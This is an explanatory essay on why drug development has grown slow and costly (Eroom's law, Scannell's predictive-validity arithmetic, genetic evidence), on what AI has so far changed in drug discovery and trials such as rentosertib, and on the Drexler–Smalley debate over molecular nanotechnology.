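| Phase 3 | 630 | 26 months | $89 million | 66% |
| FDA review | – | 16 months | $3 million | 88% |

The stages of drug development add up to nearly ten years, and 8.5% of the drugs that enter animal testing complete all of them. Phase 2 has the highest failure rate because it is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients.

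Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that clinical development, the human-trial stage, took a median of 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024 and back at its 2022 peak. Part of the increase was idle time between trials, which grew by three months according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

Developing a drug that passes every stage costs $173 million, including studies after approval. Including spending on drugs that fail brings the cost of each approved drug to $516 million. Adding the 11% a year that the money could have earned elsewhere in the years before the drug goes on sale raises the total to $879 million. Other estimates range from $314 million to $4.46 billion, depending on the type of drug, the data and the assumptions.

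Failure and delay make the early stages much more expensive than they look. Animal testing costs $12 million per drug, but a company has to test about 12 drugs for each one that reaches the market, so it spends $139 million per marketed drug. Capital costs raise that to about $350 million, or 40% of the total.

Sertkaya and colleagues didn't cover discovery. An older estimate in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* puts discovery and animal testing together at 33% of the cash cost of a new drug, and human trials at 63%. Even if everything before the first human trial were free, the cash cost per drug would fall by only a third, unless better early work also reduced later failures.

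### Eroom's law and financial returns

In 2012 Jack Scannell, a drug-industry analyst, and three colleagues measured how many new drugs the FDA had approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly hundredfold fall over six decades. They called this trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law.

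FDA approvals stayed at 20 to 30 drugs a year until about 2010 while spending kept rising, according to the OECD's *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Annual approvals have since roughly doubled. Scannell said in a 2026 interview with Lubroth, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that drugs per billion dollars had "bumped around flat" since 2010. This is an improvement, because if the earlier halving had continued, a billion dollars would now produce less than a third as many drugs as it did in 2010.

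Counting approvals is a crude way to measure progress, though. Many recent drugs treat rare diseases, so fewer patients can benefit from each one. In 1950 the FDA didn't require proof that a drug worked, so some of that era's approvals may have been for drugs that didn't work.

Financial returns followed a different path because they also depend on prices and sales. Profits grew fast enough to keep returns high until about 2000, even as research spending per new drug rose. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* tracks the expected annual return on late-stage drugs at the largest companies. That return fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.5% in 2019, jumped briefly while Covid vaccines and treatments were in development, and reached 7.0% in 2025.

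Most of the latest recovery came from GLP-1 drugs, which treat obesity and diabetes. Without them, the 2025 return would have been 2.9%. Even 7% is below the range of estimates for the industry's cost of capital, which Sertkaya and colleagues give as 8.1% to 14.5%.

The average cost of developing a drug at the roughly 20 large companies Deloitte covers rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. American consumer prices rose by nearly half over those years, so if the figures aren't adjusted for inflation, the real increase was about 50%. This looks worse than Scannell's flat trend, but he counts the whole industry.

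### Genome sequencing

The US government's National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that reading a human genome cost $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022, a fall of about 44% a year, compared with 39% for transistors. The steepest drop came between 2007 and 2011, when a new generation of machines cut the cost from about $9 million to under $8,000. In February 2025 the equipment maker Ultima Genomics advertised a price of $80, which covers the chemicals but not the machine, staff or analysis.

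Earlier machines typically read 96 pieces of DNA at once, each in its own thin tube, while the new ones read hundreds of millions. In the most common method, a technician breaks the DNA into short pieces and fixes them to a glass slide, where enzymes copy each piece into a tiny cluster. The machine then washes the slide with the four chemical letters of DNA, each carrying a dye and a block that stops a second letter from attaching behind it. One letter attaches to every growing strand, a camera records the colours, and another wash removes the dyes and blocks so the cycle can repeat.

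After 150 cycles, the machine has read 150 letters of every piece, and software works out where each piece belongs in the genome. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, and laboratories usually read each one about 30 times to catch errors, which takes about 600 million pieces.

In DNA sequencing, a wash costs about the same however many pieces of DNA are on the slide. Packing the pieces more tightly cuts the cost of reading each letter, much as printing more transistors on a wafer cut the cost of each transistor. A smaller cluster of DNA also carries the same information as a larger one. Researchers can't shrink a clinical trial this way, because each patient has to take the drug for long enough to show whether it helps.

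Other laboratory tools improved. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of drug-like compounds a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and that testing a compound against a protein became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s.

### What genetics gave drug makers

Cheap sequencing helps researchers choose drug targets. If people born with a less active version of a gene seldom get a certain disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein may prevent or treat it. Minikel, Painter and colleagues tested this idea in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024). They examined 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease and checked which had support from studies linking the target's gene to that disease or a very similar one. Supported pairings were 2.6 times as likely as the others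 to get from phase 1 to approval. Most of the advantage appeared in phases 2 and 3, where trials test whether a drug works.

Researchers found most of these genetic links only after work on the drugs began, so the result doesn't by itself show that genetics can predict which drugs will succeed. In *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, King, Davis and Degner (2019) found that the evidence did predict later successes for diseases caused by a single gene.

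The size of the advantage depends on the trial data. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reproduced the 2.6 figure with the original records and got 2.9 with one carefully edited public database. When they pooled several public databases, the ratio fell to 1.5. The pooled data listed many more uses for each drug and had a much higher overall success rate, which leaves less room for one group to succeed more often than another. The advantage therefore looks real, and the higher figures come from cleaner data.

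Genetic evidence has so far done little for the industry as a whole, because only 4.8% of the pairings of drug target and disease now in human trials have genetic support. If those succeed 2.6 times as often as the rest, they raise the average success rate by less than 8%. Programmes that started from a genetic discovery took an average of 13 years from that discovery to reach their first trial and 21 to win approval, so much of the benefit from recent discoveries may still be to come.

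However, linking more genes to a disease doesn't necessarily yield more good drug targets. Large studies since 2020 have linked another 645 genes to type 2 diabetes, but only two of them are targets of approved diabetes drugs. By comparison, four of the 19 genes known to cause inherited forms of diabetes or related conditions are targets of such drugs.

### Four explanations for the decline

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes in 2012, and he still thinks they are broadly right for the period up to 2010.

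One reason is competition from effective older drugs. When a patent expires, generic copies often sell for about a tenth of the original price, and a new drug has to offer something that they don't. Generics filled about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now fill more than 90%. Companies therefore move to diseases that have no good treatment, often because researchers have already failed to find one. *The productivity crisis in pharmaceutical R&D* (2011), which analysed more than 28,000 compounds, found investment shifting towards difficult targets with less competition. Chipmakers also compete with their older products, but for decades they knew how to improve on them.

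This explanation fits a sixty-year decline, because the stock of good drugs grew throughout. It is weaker for the early decades, because health systems began routinely trying generics first only in the 1980s, after research efficiency had fallen a long way.

Regulation also became stricter. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them outside the United States. The amendment required companies to prove that a drug worked, in addition to proving that it was safe. Regulators added more requirements after later scandals and rarely removed any. The amendment surely added to the decline in efficiency, but it can't have started it, because the decline was already under way in the 1950s.

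The FDA's own review accounts for very little of the added cost, at $3 million of the $173 million spent on a successful drug. Producing the evidence the FDA requires is the expensive part, and companies would need some of that evidence anyway to persuade doctors to prescribe a new drug and insurers to pay for it.

Scannell originally called this cause the "cautious regulator" but now says he might rename it, because the regulator probably reflects what society expects. He said that doctors in 1950 treated patients as "experimental material" and that most people wouldn't want to go back to that. If he is right, a new head of the FDA couldn't lower the standard very far without public support for taking more risk.

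Overspending is harder to defend as a major cause. The argument is that high returns encouraged companies to answer every problem with more staff and money, partly because large budgets brought status. But Sertkaya and colleagues found that research spending rose from 11.9% of the industry's sales in 2008 to 17.7% in 2019, while the fall in drugs per dollar stopped. Wasteful spending probably matters more in particular fields. Scannell describes cancer research as a gold rush, in which high American prices have drawn too many companies to the same few targets. Only 4.1% of cancer drugs that enter animal testing reach the market, about half the average.

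The last cause Scannell gives is too much faith in molecular screening. In the 1960s the pharmacologist James Black helped develop beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, by testing compounds on beating pieces of guinea-pig heart. Scannell recalls hearing that when Black's team worked on drugs for stomach acid in the early 1970s, some of its tests in live animals simultaneously measured a compound's strength, side effects and how the body handled it. Each round of testing was slow and covered very few compounds, but it revealed a lot about each one.

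By the 1990s companies had largely switched to testing huge collections of compounds against a single isolated protein. This was quicker and easier to organise, but early users selected for strength first and often ended up with compounds that were poor in other respects.

If screening had produced better candidates, fewer should have failed in trials. Scannell and Bosley report that drugs were more likely to fail than in the 1970s, and IQVIA (2026) describes recent success rates as "holding steady". But screening can't explain the decline before the 1980s. Of the four causes, only the growing stock of good drugs and the gradual tightening of standards applied for most of the period.

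### Why a slightly better test can beat a hundredfold larger search

Scannell and Bosley offered a way to connect these causes by treating drug research as a series of decisions, each using a cheap test to guess the result of a more expensive one. A test's predictive validity, meaning how closely its results track what later happens in patients, matters most. They measured it as a correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

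Let $Y$ be a compound's score on the test and $R$ its eventual performance in patients, both measured in standard deviations from the average compound. In the simplest version of the model,

$$R = \rho Y + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random variation that the test can't detect. Suppose that 1% of compounds are good enough to succeed, which means that $R$ must be at least 2.33. A company screens compounds and keeps the best one in every 10,000. Compounds that pass this cut score 3.96 on average.

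If the test has a correlation of 0.4, their expected performance in patients is $0.4 \times 3.96$, or 1.58. That is well below 2.33, so most fail, and 21% succeed through favourable random variation.

Now the company screens a hundred times as many compounds and keeps only the best one in a million. Very high scores are so rare that this enormous effort raises the average score by just one standard deviation, to 4.95. Expected performance rises to $0.4 \times 4.95$, or 1.98. If the company instead returns to the smaller search and improves the correlation to 0.5, expected performance is $0.5 \times 3.96$, which is also 1.98. The success rates are almost identical:

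| Correlation with patient outcome | Compounds screened for each one kept | Expected performance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 1.58 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 1,000,000 | 1.98 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 1.98 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.40 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 3.3% |

The last two rows show why a company should improve a bad test before using it to screen more compounds. With a correlation of 0.1, screening a hundred times as many compounds makes hardly any difference.

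Screening more compounds helps much more when the test is already good and successful compounds are extremely rare. But over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley explored, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many compounds.

Several mediocre tests in a row are a poor substitute for one good test. In another of their examples, 10% of compounds are good and each test passes the top 10%. With a single test at a correlation of 0.9, a company screens 14 compounds for every good one it finds, compared with 33 for two tests at 0.7 and 70 for three at 0.6. Compounds that pass the single test are also more likely to be good.

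Scannell and Bosley think the average test became less predictive over time because good tests fell out of use once they had led to effective drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so companies used them to find drugs that worked. Those drugs became cheap generics, which left little reason to keep searching. Researchers moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the tests are poor. A poor test can stay in use for decades because it never leads to the cure that would end the search. On this account, competition from old drugs and reliance on weak screening are parts of the same process.

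The idea also fits the improvement after 2010. Genetic methods let researchers identify patients whose disease has a single, known cause, and researchers can build a better test for such a disease. Approvals for rare diseases and particular types of cancer increased accordingly.

The claim that falling predictive validity caused much of Eroom's law remains a hypothesis, because nobody can measure how validity has changed since 1950. That would require giving a large number of compounds, including all the bad ones, to people as well as to laboratory models. Scannell also has a professional interest in the subject, since he used to run a consultancy that assessed disease models and now runs a biotech company. His interest doesn't affect the arithmetic, but the causal claim needs historical evidence that he doesn't have.

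### Why companies underinvest in better tests

A company can patent a new molecule much more easily than it can keep the benefit of a better test to itself. Cancer researchers told Scannell that they knew their models were poor. But if they paid for a better model and used it to find a promising target, competitors would learn the target from the first published trial results and could make their own drugs against it without having paid for the model.

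The spreadsheets that companies use to value drugs make the problem worse. They usually give each stage a fixed success rate, as if the result of one trial said nothing about the next. Scannell and a colleague, John Mellnik, proposed splitting that rate into two parts:

$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{good}) \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good}) + P(\text{bad}) \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})$$

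In an invented example with realistic success rates, a hundred drugs enter phase 2 and 25 of them work. The trials pass 23 of the good drugs and 13 of the bad ones, so 36 go on to phase 3, where the 23 good ones, or 64%, succeed. Better phase 2 trials would pass the same 23 good drugs but only six bad ones. The company would avoid seven phase 3 programmes that would have failed, saving about $620 million at $89 million each. But a spreadsheet that kept the phase 3 success rate at 64% would forecast only about 19 approvals from the 29 remaining drugs, instead of 23, making the better trials look like a loss.

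Scannell found that drug-company scientists often knew far more than he did about the faults of their models, but rarely called the models bad because managers might then cancel their projects.

University researchers have little incentive to compare mouse models with human disease, even though anyone could use the results. The work is slow and dull, and it seldom leads to a paper in a famous journal. An exciting result can help a career more, even if it turns out to be wrong. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that other laboratories can't reproduce 75% to 90% of the preclinical findings in high-profile journals, and companies choose some of their drug targets from that literature.

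According to the OECD essay, companies have too much incentive to invest in new compounds and too little to invest in tests that could identify which ones work. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, and companies had chosen them with laboratory models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

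## What AI has changed in drug development so far

By December 2026, AI had sped up the early laboratory stages of drug development, but there was little evidence that it had raised the share of drugs that work in patients. No drug designed by generative AI had yet finished phase 3.

### Designing proteins and small molecules

Many modern drugs, including antibodies, are proteins that work by binding to a particular target in the body. Designing a new one usually takes specialised software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes how the company's general-purpose models did part of this work by reasoning and writing code. For one target, a receptor on immune cells, the model proposed two ways a small protein might bind to it. It then wrote and ran programs to explore protein shapes and amino acids that would allow each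 kind of binding.

A partner company, Onava, made 322 of these small proteins and tested them against five human targets. According to *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026), 35 of them, or 10.9%, showed evidence of binding. At that rate, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. Results varied widely by target, though, with one accounting for 18 of the 35 hits and another for only one.

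Specialised models chose the amino acids for each shape and filtered the candidates before Onava made any. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a higher hit rate of 19%. GPT-6 did much better when it started from antibodies that already worked. About two-thirds of the 272 antibody fragments it redesigned still bound their targets.

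Binding is only the first requirement for a drug. Faisal adds that OpenAI published no figures on how tightly the proteins bind, how strongly they act or whether they are toxic.

Small-molecule drugs, which usually come as pills, have a longer record. Insilico Medicine, a biotech company that uses AI to choose targets and design molecules, says its projects take an average of 13 months to produce a candidate for clinical development. The company's *AI Meets IPF* puts the industry average at two and a half to four years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that such figures are self-reported, and companies can also choose easier projects. But saving even a year and a half would be substantial.

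### The rentosertib trial

Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and eventually kills. The company's software ranked proteins by their links to scarring and ageing, and a protein called TNIK ranked highest. Cancer researchers already knew TNIK, but nobody had tried to treat scarring by blocking it. A second AI system then generated molecules to fit a pocket in the protein. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to naming a drug candidate. Insilico first tested the drug's safety in healthy volunteers.

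The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety, but the team also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml in the 17 on placebo.

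*TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* (2026) notes that the high-dose group's average gain of 98 ml exceeds the roughly 80 ml that doctors consider a meaningful change. But the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval was 11 to 186 ml for the high-dose group and −116 to 76 ml for the placebo group. The difference between the groups is about 119 ml, with a range from slightly below zero to about 245 ml by a rough calculation from those two intervals. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* describes the 98 ml as a statistically significant improvement over placebo, but it is the change from the patients' own starting point.

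One placebo patient's readings differed by more than 600 ml between screening and the start of treatment. In a group of 17, an error of that size moves the average by 35 ml. The highlighted result also comes from one of three dose groups, and testing three groups makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. According to AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, although patients on the highest dose reported less trouble with coughing. Some patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium.

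So the trial gave Insilico a good reason to run a larger one, but it didn't establish that the drug works. Twelve weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years, and the main trials of the two existing drugs lasted 52 weeks. A similar American trial, planned for 60 patients, also lasts only 12 weeks, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given rentosertib to the first patient in a phase 3 trial. The last phase 2a patient had finished about 25 months earlier, in August 2024. That gap was longer than the company had taken to find the target and design the drug. Phase 3 began 39 months after the first patients enrolled in phase 2a in June 2023, compared with the 27 months that Sertkaya and colleagues estimated as typical.

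### Success rates and approvals

One trial says little about AI-derived drugs in general. The most widely cited count is a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues of 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the underlying numbers, and *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) gives historical rates for comparison:

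| Phase | AI-derived drugs that succeeded | Success rate | 95% confidence interval | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68–97% | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | About 40% |

The phase 1 rate looks better than usual, even allowing for the small sample. The phase 2 rate could mean that AI has made drugs much worse, much better or no different. The analysis also defined AI-derived drugs broadly, including vaccines and old drugs that AI had matched to new diseases.

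*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) suggests that the pattern arises because success in phase 1 depends mostly on the molecule, whereas success in phase 2 depends on the biology of the disease. AI seems to be good at designing molecules with drug-like properties, which helps mainly in phase 1. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, object that most AI programmes have used well-understood targets and chemistry, which carry less risk of safety problems anyway. If so, even the phase 1 advantage may come more from cautious choices of target and chemistry than from better design.

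Several setbacks fit the first explanation. Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type didn't work well, according to *AI in Drug Discovery* (2026). Improving a molecule won't make a drug effective if its target has too little effect on the disease. Passing phase 1 also doesn't guarantee further development. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug, was dropped after phase 1 despite a good safety record.

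A higher phase 1 success rate would still reduce the cost of developing a drug. Based on figures from Sertkaya and colleagues, companies spend about $450 million on animal tests and human trials for each approved drug, including the failures. Raising phase 1 success from 60% to 88% and changing nothing else would reduce that by about $60 million, or 14%. ProMarket reports that Boston Consulting Group also found a "positive but modest" net effect.

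IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a newer, higher count of AI-enabled drugs in human trials, presented at that year's meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. The analysis found 117 drugs from 63 companies, and 60 of the drugs had completed phase 1. A drug can complete a phase without succeeding in it, so these numbers don't show whether the drugs work and can't be used to update the table.

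Whether regulators have approved an AI-derived drug depends on what counts as AI-derived. Insilico describes its phase 3 trial as the world's first for a drug from generative AI. If that is right, regulators can't have approved such a drug yet, because the trial began only in September. The answer is less clear under looser definitions, because chemists have used computer models for decades and, as IntuitionLabs points out, the FDA's approval records don't show whether a company used AI to discover a drug.

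### Speed compared with better choices

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, five for discovery and seven for everything after it. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take seven years. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show why adding processors speeds up a program only so far. If a share $p$ of the original time becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

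$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With $p$ at 5/12, even an infinite $s$ gives a factor of only 12/7, or about 1.7. Cutting the five years to Insilico's 13 months would already bring the total down to about eight years, and further advances in discovery could save at most the remaining 13 months.

Better choices affect cost in a different way. On the figures of Sertkaya and colleagues, about one in eight drugs that enter human trials wins approval. A successful drug costs $117 million to take through the three phases, while a failed one costs about $27.5 million on average, because most fail before phase 3. Each approval therefore comes with seven failures, and the trial bill in millions of dollars is

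$$117 + 7 \times 27.5 \approx 310$$

If AI doubled the share that succeed to one in four, each approval would come with only three failures:

$$117 + 3 \times 27.5 \approx 200$$

Doubling the success rate would cut trial spending per approved drug by about 35%. Spending on failures would fall by more than half, but the total would fall by less than half because successful drugs cost more to test. Companies would also need half as many animal-testing programmes per approval, so combined spending on animal tests and trials would fall by 40%, from about $450 million to $270 million.

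Raising the success rate of trials would increase the number of new drugs more than speeding up discovery would. If companies ran the same number of trials every year, instant discovery would bring each new drug to patients five years sooner, but it wouldn't permanently increase the number approved per year. Doubling the success rate would double that number for as long as the improvement lasted. Faster discovery could also increase approvals if companies spent the savings on more trials, but they would then pay for more failures.

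### Better disease models and faster trials

Whether AI can improve those choices depends largely on its training data. Scannell told Lubroth that an AI trained on bad disease models only adds to "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". His own arithmetic from the previous section shows how far this is true. Suppose an AI's predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with a laboratory test, and the test has a predictive validity (its correlation with results in patients) of 0.4. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the AI's correlation with patients is

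$$0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$$

The AI is a slightly worse guide than the test it imitates, but it can search far more compounds. Here is how that trade works out when 1% of compounds are good enough to succeed:

| Method | Correlation with patient outcome | Compounds screened for each one kept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | 0.40 | 10,000 | 21% |
| AI trained on that test | 0.36 | 1,000,000 | 28% |
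| AI trained on a better test (0.5) | 0.45 | 1,000,000 | 46% |

AI trained on the poor test raises the success rate a little. But if the company also used it to produce ten times as many candidates, it would pay for about nine times as many failures. The last row shows the case Scannell is enthusiastic about, in which researchers first find a test that captures the right biology and then use AI to get more out of it.

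Some companies are trying to do this with data from human patients instead of mice or simple cell cultures. Scannell named Noetik as a likely example, along with Axiom, which predicts toxicity, and three firms he advises. He was judging most of them from the outside, and there is little evidence yet that their choices do better in trials. Good human data are also slow to collect. The OECD essay calls the existing data for many poorly treated diseases "lousy" by AI standards.

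AI might also shorten the trials themselves. Enrolling the 71 patients in the rentosertib trial took nine months, about three times as long as each patient was treated. Software that found eligible patients in hospital records could remove some of that delay. The saving would be proportionally smaller in a phase 3 trial that treats each patient for a year, because faster recruitment wouldn't shorten the time needed to see how the disease progresses.

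Simulated patients could reduce the number of real patients a trial needs. A model trained on past records might predict how each participant would have fared without the drug, so that fewer people had to take a placebo. Perfect predictions of this kind would have narrowed the uncertainty about the drug's effect in the rentosertib trial by about 30%. Predicting how patients will respond to a new drug, which is what phase 2 trials exist to find out, is much harder because no past patient has taken it. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* concludes that evidence that AI's early gains carry over into human trials remains limited.

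Scannell also doubts that the companies making these advances will earn most of the money. If AI makes promising molecules plentiful while trials stay scarce and expensive, the firms that can run trials gain bargaining power. The terms of a March 2026 deal between Insilico and the drug company Eli Lilly are consistent with this. IntuitionLabs reports that Lilly agreed to pay up to $2.75 billion, with only $115 million (about 4%) upfront.

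## Why molecular nanotechnology has not arrived

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way to build objects by mechanically placing molecules with atomic precision under computer control. If it worked, people could copy physical goods almost as easily as files, by downloading a design and feeding cheap chemicals to a machine. Researchers needed no reactor licence, building permit or clinical trial to try it, but nobody has built a working factory of this kind.

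### What Drexler proposed

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described the idea of molecular nanotechnology in a 1981 paper, then in a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), and a technical one, *Nanosystems* (1992). He was encouraged by the example of ribosomes, molecular machines in living cells that link amino acids into proteins in the order set by genetic instructions. According to *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022), a human ribosome adds about two amino acids a second, while laboratory equipment takes two and a half minutes to add one. Drexler suggested designing proteins to serve as machine parts. The resulting machines would then build a second generation, made of harder materials and able to work without water.

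Mature molecular nanotechnology would be a factory that might fit on a desk. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the basic step, which would usually take place in a vacuum. A tool carrying one or more atoms would approach the part under construction, bond the atoms to it, then withdraw and collect more. Other devices would assemble the finished parts into larger ones.

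Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, lists the performance that Drexler calculated. Each device would carry out more than a million operations a second, and a factory would make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about $5 \times 10^{25}$ atoms. If each operation adds one atom, the factory needs

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{25}}{10^6 \times 10^4} = 5 \times 10^{15}$$

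devices. Nobody could make that many one at a time, so the machines would have to build more machines. Drexler calculated that a production system could double itself in under 10,000 seconds too. Starting from one device, 52 doublings would give the required number in about six days.

Machines that copy themselves would also make equipment very cheap. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares the result to farming, where plants make more plants, and so expects most manufactured goods to cost no more per pound than wood or wheat. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, puts the cost at tens of cents per kilogram, excluding legal and regulatory costs, and suggests that product design might become the largest expense. Physical goods would then have nearly the same economics as software, with a high cost for the first copy and almost none for the rest. In *Economic Impact of the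 Personal Nanofactory*, Freitas (2006) even assumed that almost every household in a developed country would own a nanofactory within 20 years of its introduction.

These estimates assume that the machine already works. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* put the cost of energy alone at about a dollar per kilogram if the factory ran on electricity, so even the proponents' figures varied severalfold.

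The physicist Richard Jones recalls in *The slow road to digital matter* (Soft Machines) that in 2005 the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025, a few years before superhuman AI. Kurzweil thought manufacturing and energy would then improve exponentially, as computing had.

### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist, was the best-known critic. In his 2001 *Scientific American* article, "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", he wrote that Drexler's tiny robots would "never" arrive. He argued that a machine would need several fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and the atoms would stick to them.

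Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the four letters they exchanged. Drexler wrote that his designs had no fingers of the kind Smalley described. They would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours during a reaction. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules without fingers.

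Smalley agreed that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but he argued that they work only in water. A machine that relied on them couldn't make anything that water destroys, and living things don't make steel, aluminium or crystals of silicon. If the machine worked without water, he wanted to know what chemistry it would use. (He overstated the restriction. The chemist Alexander Klibanov had shown in 1984 that some enzymes also work in other solvents.)

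Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring the right molecules together and keep the wrong ones apart, preventing most unwanted reactions. Chemists already made diamond, metals and semiconductors without enzymes, and accurate positioning would let engineers choose where each reaction took place. If a reaction gave the wrong product, they could change the conditions or make something else.

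In the last letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually causes a reaction, but not the intended one. Many atoms have to move in a coordinated way, and a simple arm controls only a few of those movements. An enzyme guides the rest by surrounding the molecules with a carefully shaped group of atoms. Smalley expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably without such help.

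The ribosome is strong evidence that a machine can build molecules to a plan. But it is soft, sits in water and depends on random motion to bring it materials, so it doesn't show that a dry, rigid machine could do the same. At a 2005 debate in Nottingham, which the physicist Philip Moriarty helped to publish, one speaker called biology "a tremendous existence proof" of nanoscale machines but asked whether it proved Drexler's version feasible. Drexler had answered Smalley's point about water by rejecting enzymes, but this also made his proposed machines less like the ribosome, his best example.

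Smalley's doubt about the list of reactions was harder to dismiss, and Drexler's supporters tried to answer it. By September 2007 the Nanofactory Collaboration, an informal research group started by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, had used computers to analyse 65 reaction sequences and check for plausible side reactions. Together, the sequences would let nine tools build diamond, carbon nanotubes and more of the same tools. This was a serious reply, but the group still needed experiments to show that the reactions worked.

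A National Academies committee had asked for such experiments in 2006. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific errors in Drexler's calculations but didn't accept them as a reliable guide to the speed, error rate or efficiency of a real factory.

### Why small machines behave differently

Jones gave a more detailed criticism than Smalley. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, he explained why engineers can't simply shrink a submarine until it fits inside a blood vessel. One reason is that water seems much thicker to a small object. Engineers measure this with the Reynolds number, which compares an object's tendency to keep moving with the drag of the fluid around it:

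$$Re = \frac{\text{fluid density} \times \text{speed} \times \text{length}}{\text{viscosity}}$$

A human swimmer has a Reynolds number of about a million and can glide between strokes. A submarine 100 nanometres long, moving at a tenth of a millimetre a second, would have a Reynolds number of about 0.00001, so it would stop almost as soon as its motor did.

Water molecules would also constantly knock the submarine about, an effect called Brownian motion. A machine shrunk a thousandfold has a thousand times as much surface relative to its volume, so surface forces that barely affect a car engine would probably make the submarine stick to the first thing it touched.

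A factory sealed in a vacuum would avoid the drag and the collisions with water. But heat makes solid parts vibrate even in a vacuum. If an arm resists movement with stiffness $k_s$, the typical error in the position of its tip is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k_B T}{k_s}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives an error of about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of an atom's width. At 0.1 newtons per metre, the error is 0.2 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, and the arm would often miss. This is why Drexler favoured diamond and similar materials, which are very stiff.

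In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (Soft Machines, 2005), Jones accepted this method of calculation but objected that *Nanosystems* had applied it only to the tip of a single arm. He argued that the supports would also vibrate in a real machine, and that designers needed to simulate a complex mechanism with all its parts in motion.

He also doubted that the parts would keep their intended shapes, because some small clusters of diamond develop surfaces more like graphite. In the cases he could compare, detailed simulations showed much more friction than *Nanosystems* had estimated. A factory packed with moving surfaces and running at high power might therefore overheat, which would make its parts even less stable. Drexler's design for an electric motor was ingenious, but it was only an outline.

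Drexler's factory had to take in raw materials without letting in water or oxygen, which could damage the machinery. Proponents pointed to the pumps in cell membranes as a precedent. Jones replied that those pumps are flexible and sometimes let the wrong molecule through, which a cell can tolerate but the factory could not.

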